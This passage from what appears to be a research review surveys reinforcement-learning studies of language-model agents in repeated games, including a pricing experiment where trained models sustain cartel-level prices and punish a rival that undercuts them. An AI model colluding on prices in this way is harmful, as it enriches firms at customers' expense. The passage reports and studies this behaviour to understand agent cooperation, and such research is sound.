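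The team then used a method called Advantage Alignment, which builds reciprocity into the learning rule. If an agent has recently done better than expected, the rule strengthens moves that also help its partner. If it has done worse, the rule strengthens moves that hurt the partner. The trained models cooperated with cooperators and stopped cooperating with greedy players. Withdrawing cooperation in this way punishes the right player only because there is just one other player in the game.

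Training partners also affect whether agents learn to cooperate. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that reinforcement learners learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when they trained against a varied pool of opponents and had to infer from play whom they were facing. They ended up in mutual defection when they trained against only one other learner or were told the opponent's identity at the start.

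Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, come closest to asking whether such training produces enforcers. They study a market where two firms set prices. Both firms profit if they keep prices high, at their customers' expense, but each gains by undercutting the other. A firm that responds to undercutting by cutting its own prices gives up some profit to punish the other firm.

High prices alone don't show whether a firm would punish a rival for cutting its price, so the researchers copied a running market, forced one firm in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the other firm's behaviour with what it did in the original. Even a firm that cares only about current profit lowers its own price by 29 to 44 per cent of its rival's cut. The table gives results for a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, from one training run in each setting, tested against a copy of itself.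 The last row describes Q-learners, simple programs that keep a table of how profitable each action has been.

| Trained against | Profit (0 = competition, 1 = cartel) | Share of a rival's price cut that it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 0.10 | 0% |
| A rival that copies its last price | 0.96 | 0% |
| A rival that cheats | 0.96 | 100% |
| Q-learners, trained against each other | 0.86 | 130% |

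The models in the two middle rows earned the same profit, but only the one trained against a cheat punished, and it did so weakly and in only four of nine runs. The model trained against the copying rival learned to avoid being punished but did not learn to punish, like a contributor in a public goods game who leaves the fining to others.

No language model learned to start the longer price war that would have deterred the cheat, although doing so would have been profitable. The models hardly ever tried one, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen actions that an agent tries. The Q-learners, which try everything, found it. When Tran and Yu forced price wars during training, the models learned them, but in three of four runs mostly in situations like those where the researchers had forced them. A language model's initial dispositions therefore affect both how it plays at first and which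 sanctions it can learn.

The same copying test would suit public goods games. Researchers could copy a group of agents and force one member to contribute nothing for a round. This would show whether agents that had never met a free-rider, such as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' Llama agent, would pay to fine one.

No published study seems to have trained language models by reinforcement learning in a public goods game where they can fine or pay one another. The nearest is *Everyone Contributes!* (2025), in which models take turns contributing text to a shared task and a separate evaluator scores each contribution. The payoff formula penalizes any agent that contributes less than a minimum, so no agent has to decide whether to impose the penalty. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that researchers have so far used mixed-motive games to test language models rather than train them,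 although software for training many agents together already exists.

Reinforcement learning could make language models use fines more or less often. The models already try fines when the rules mention them, so training would have an existing behavior to strengthen, unlike with the price wars. But a model that learns only from its own reward would bear the cost of each fine immediately, while the benefit would come later and go mostly to others. Without a longer horizon or an added incentive, it might learn to stop fining.
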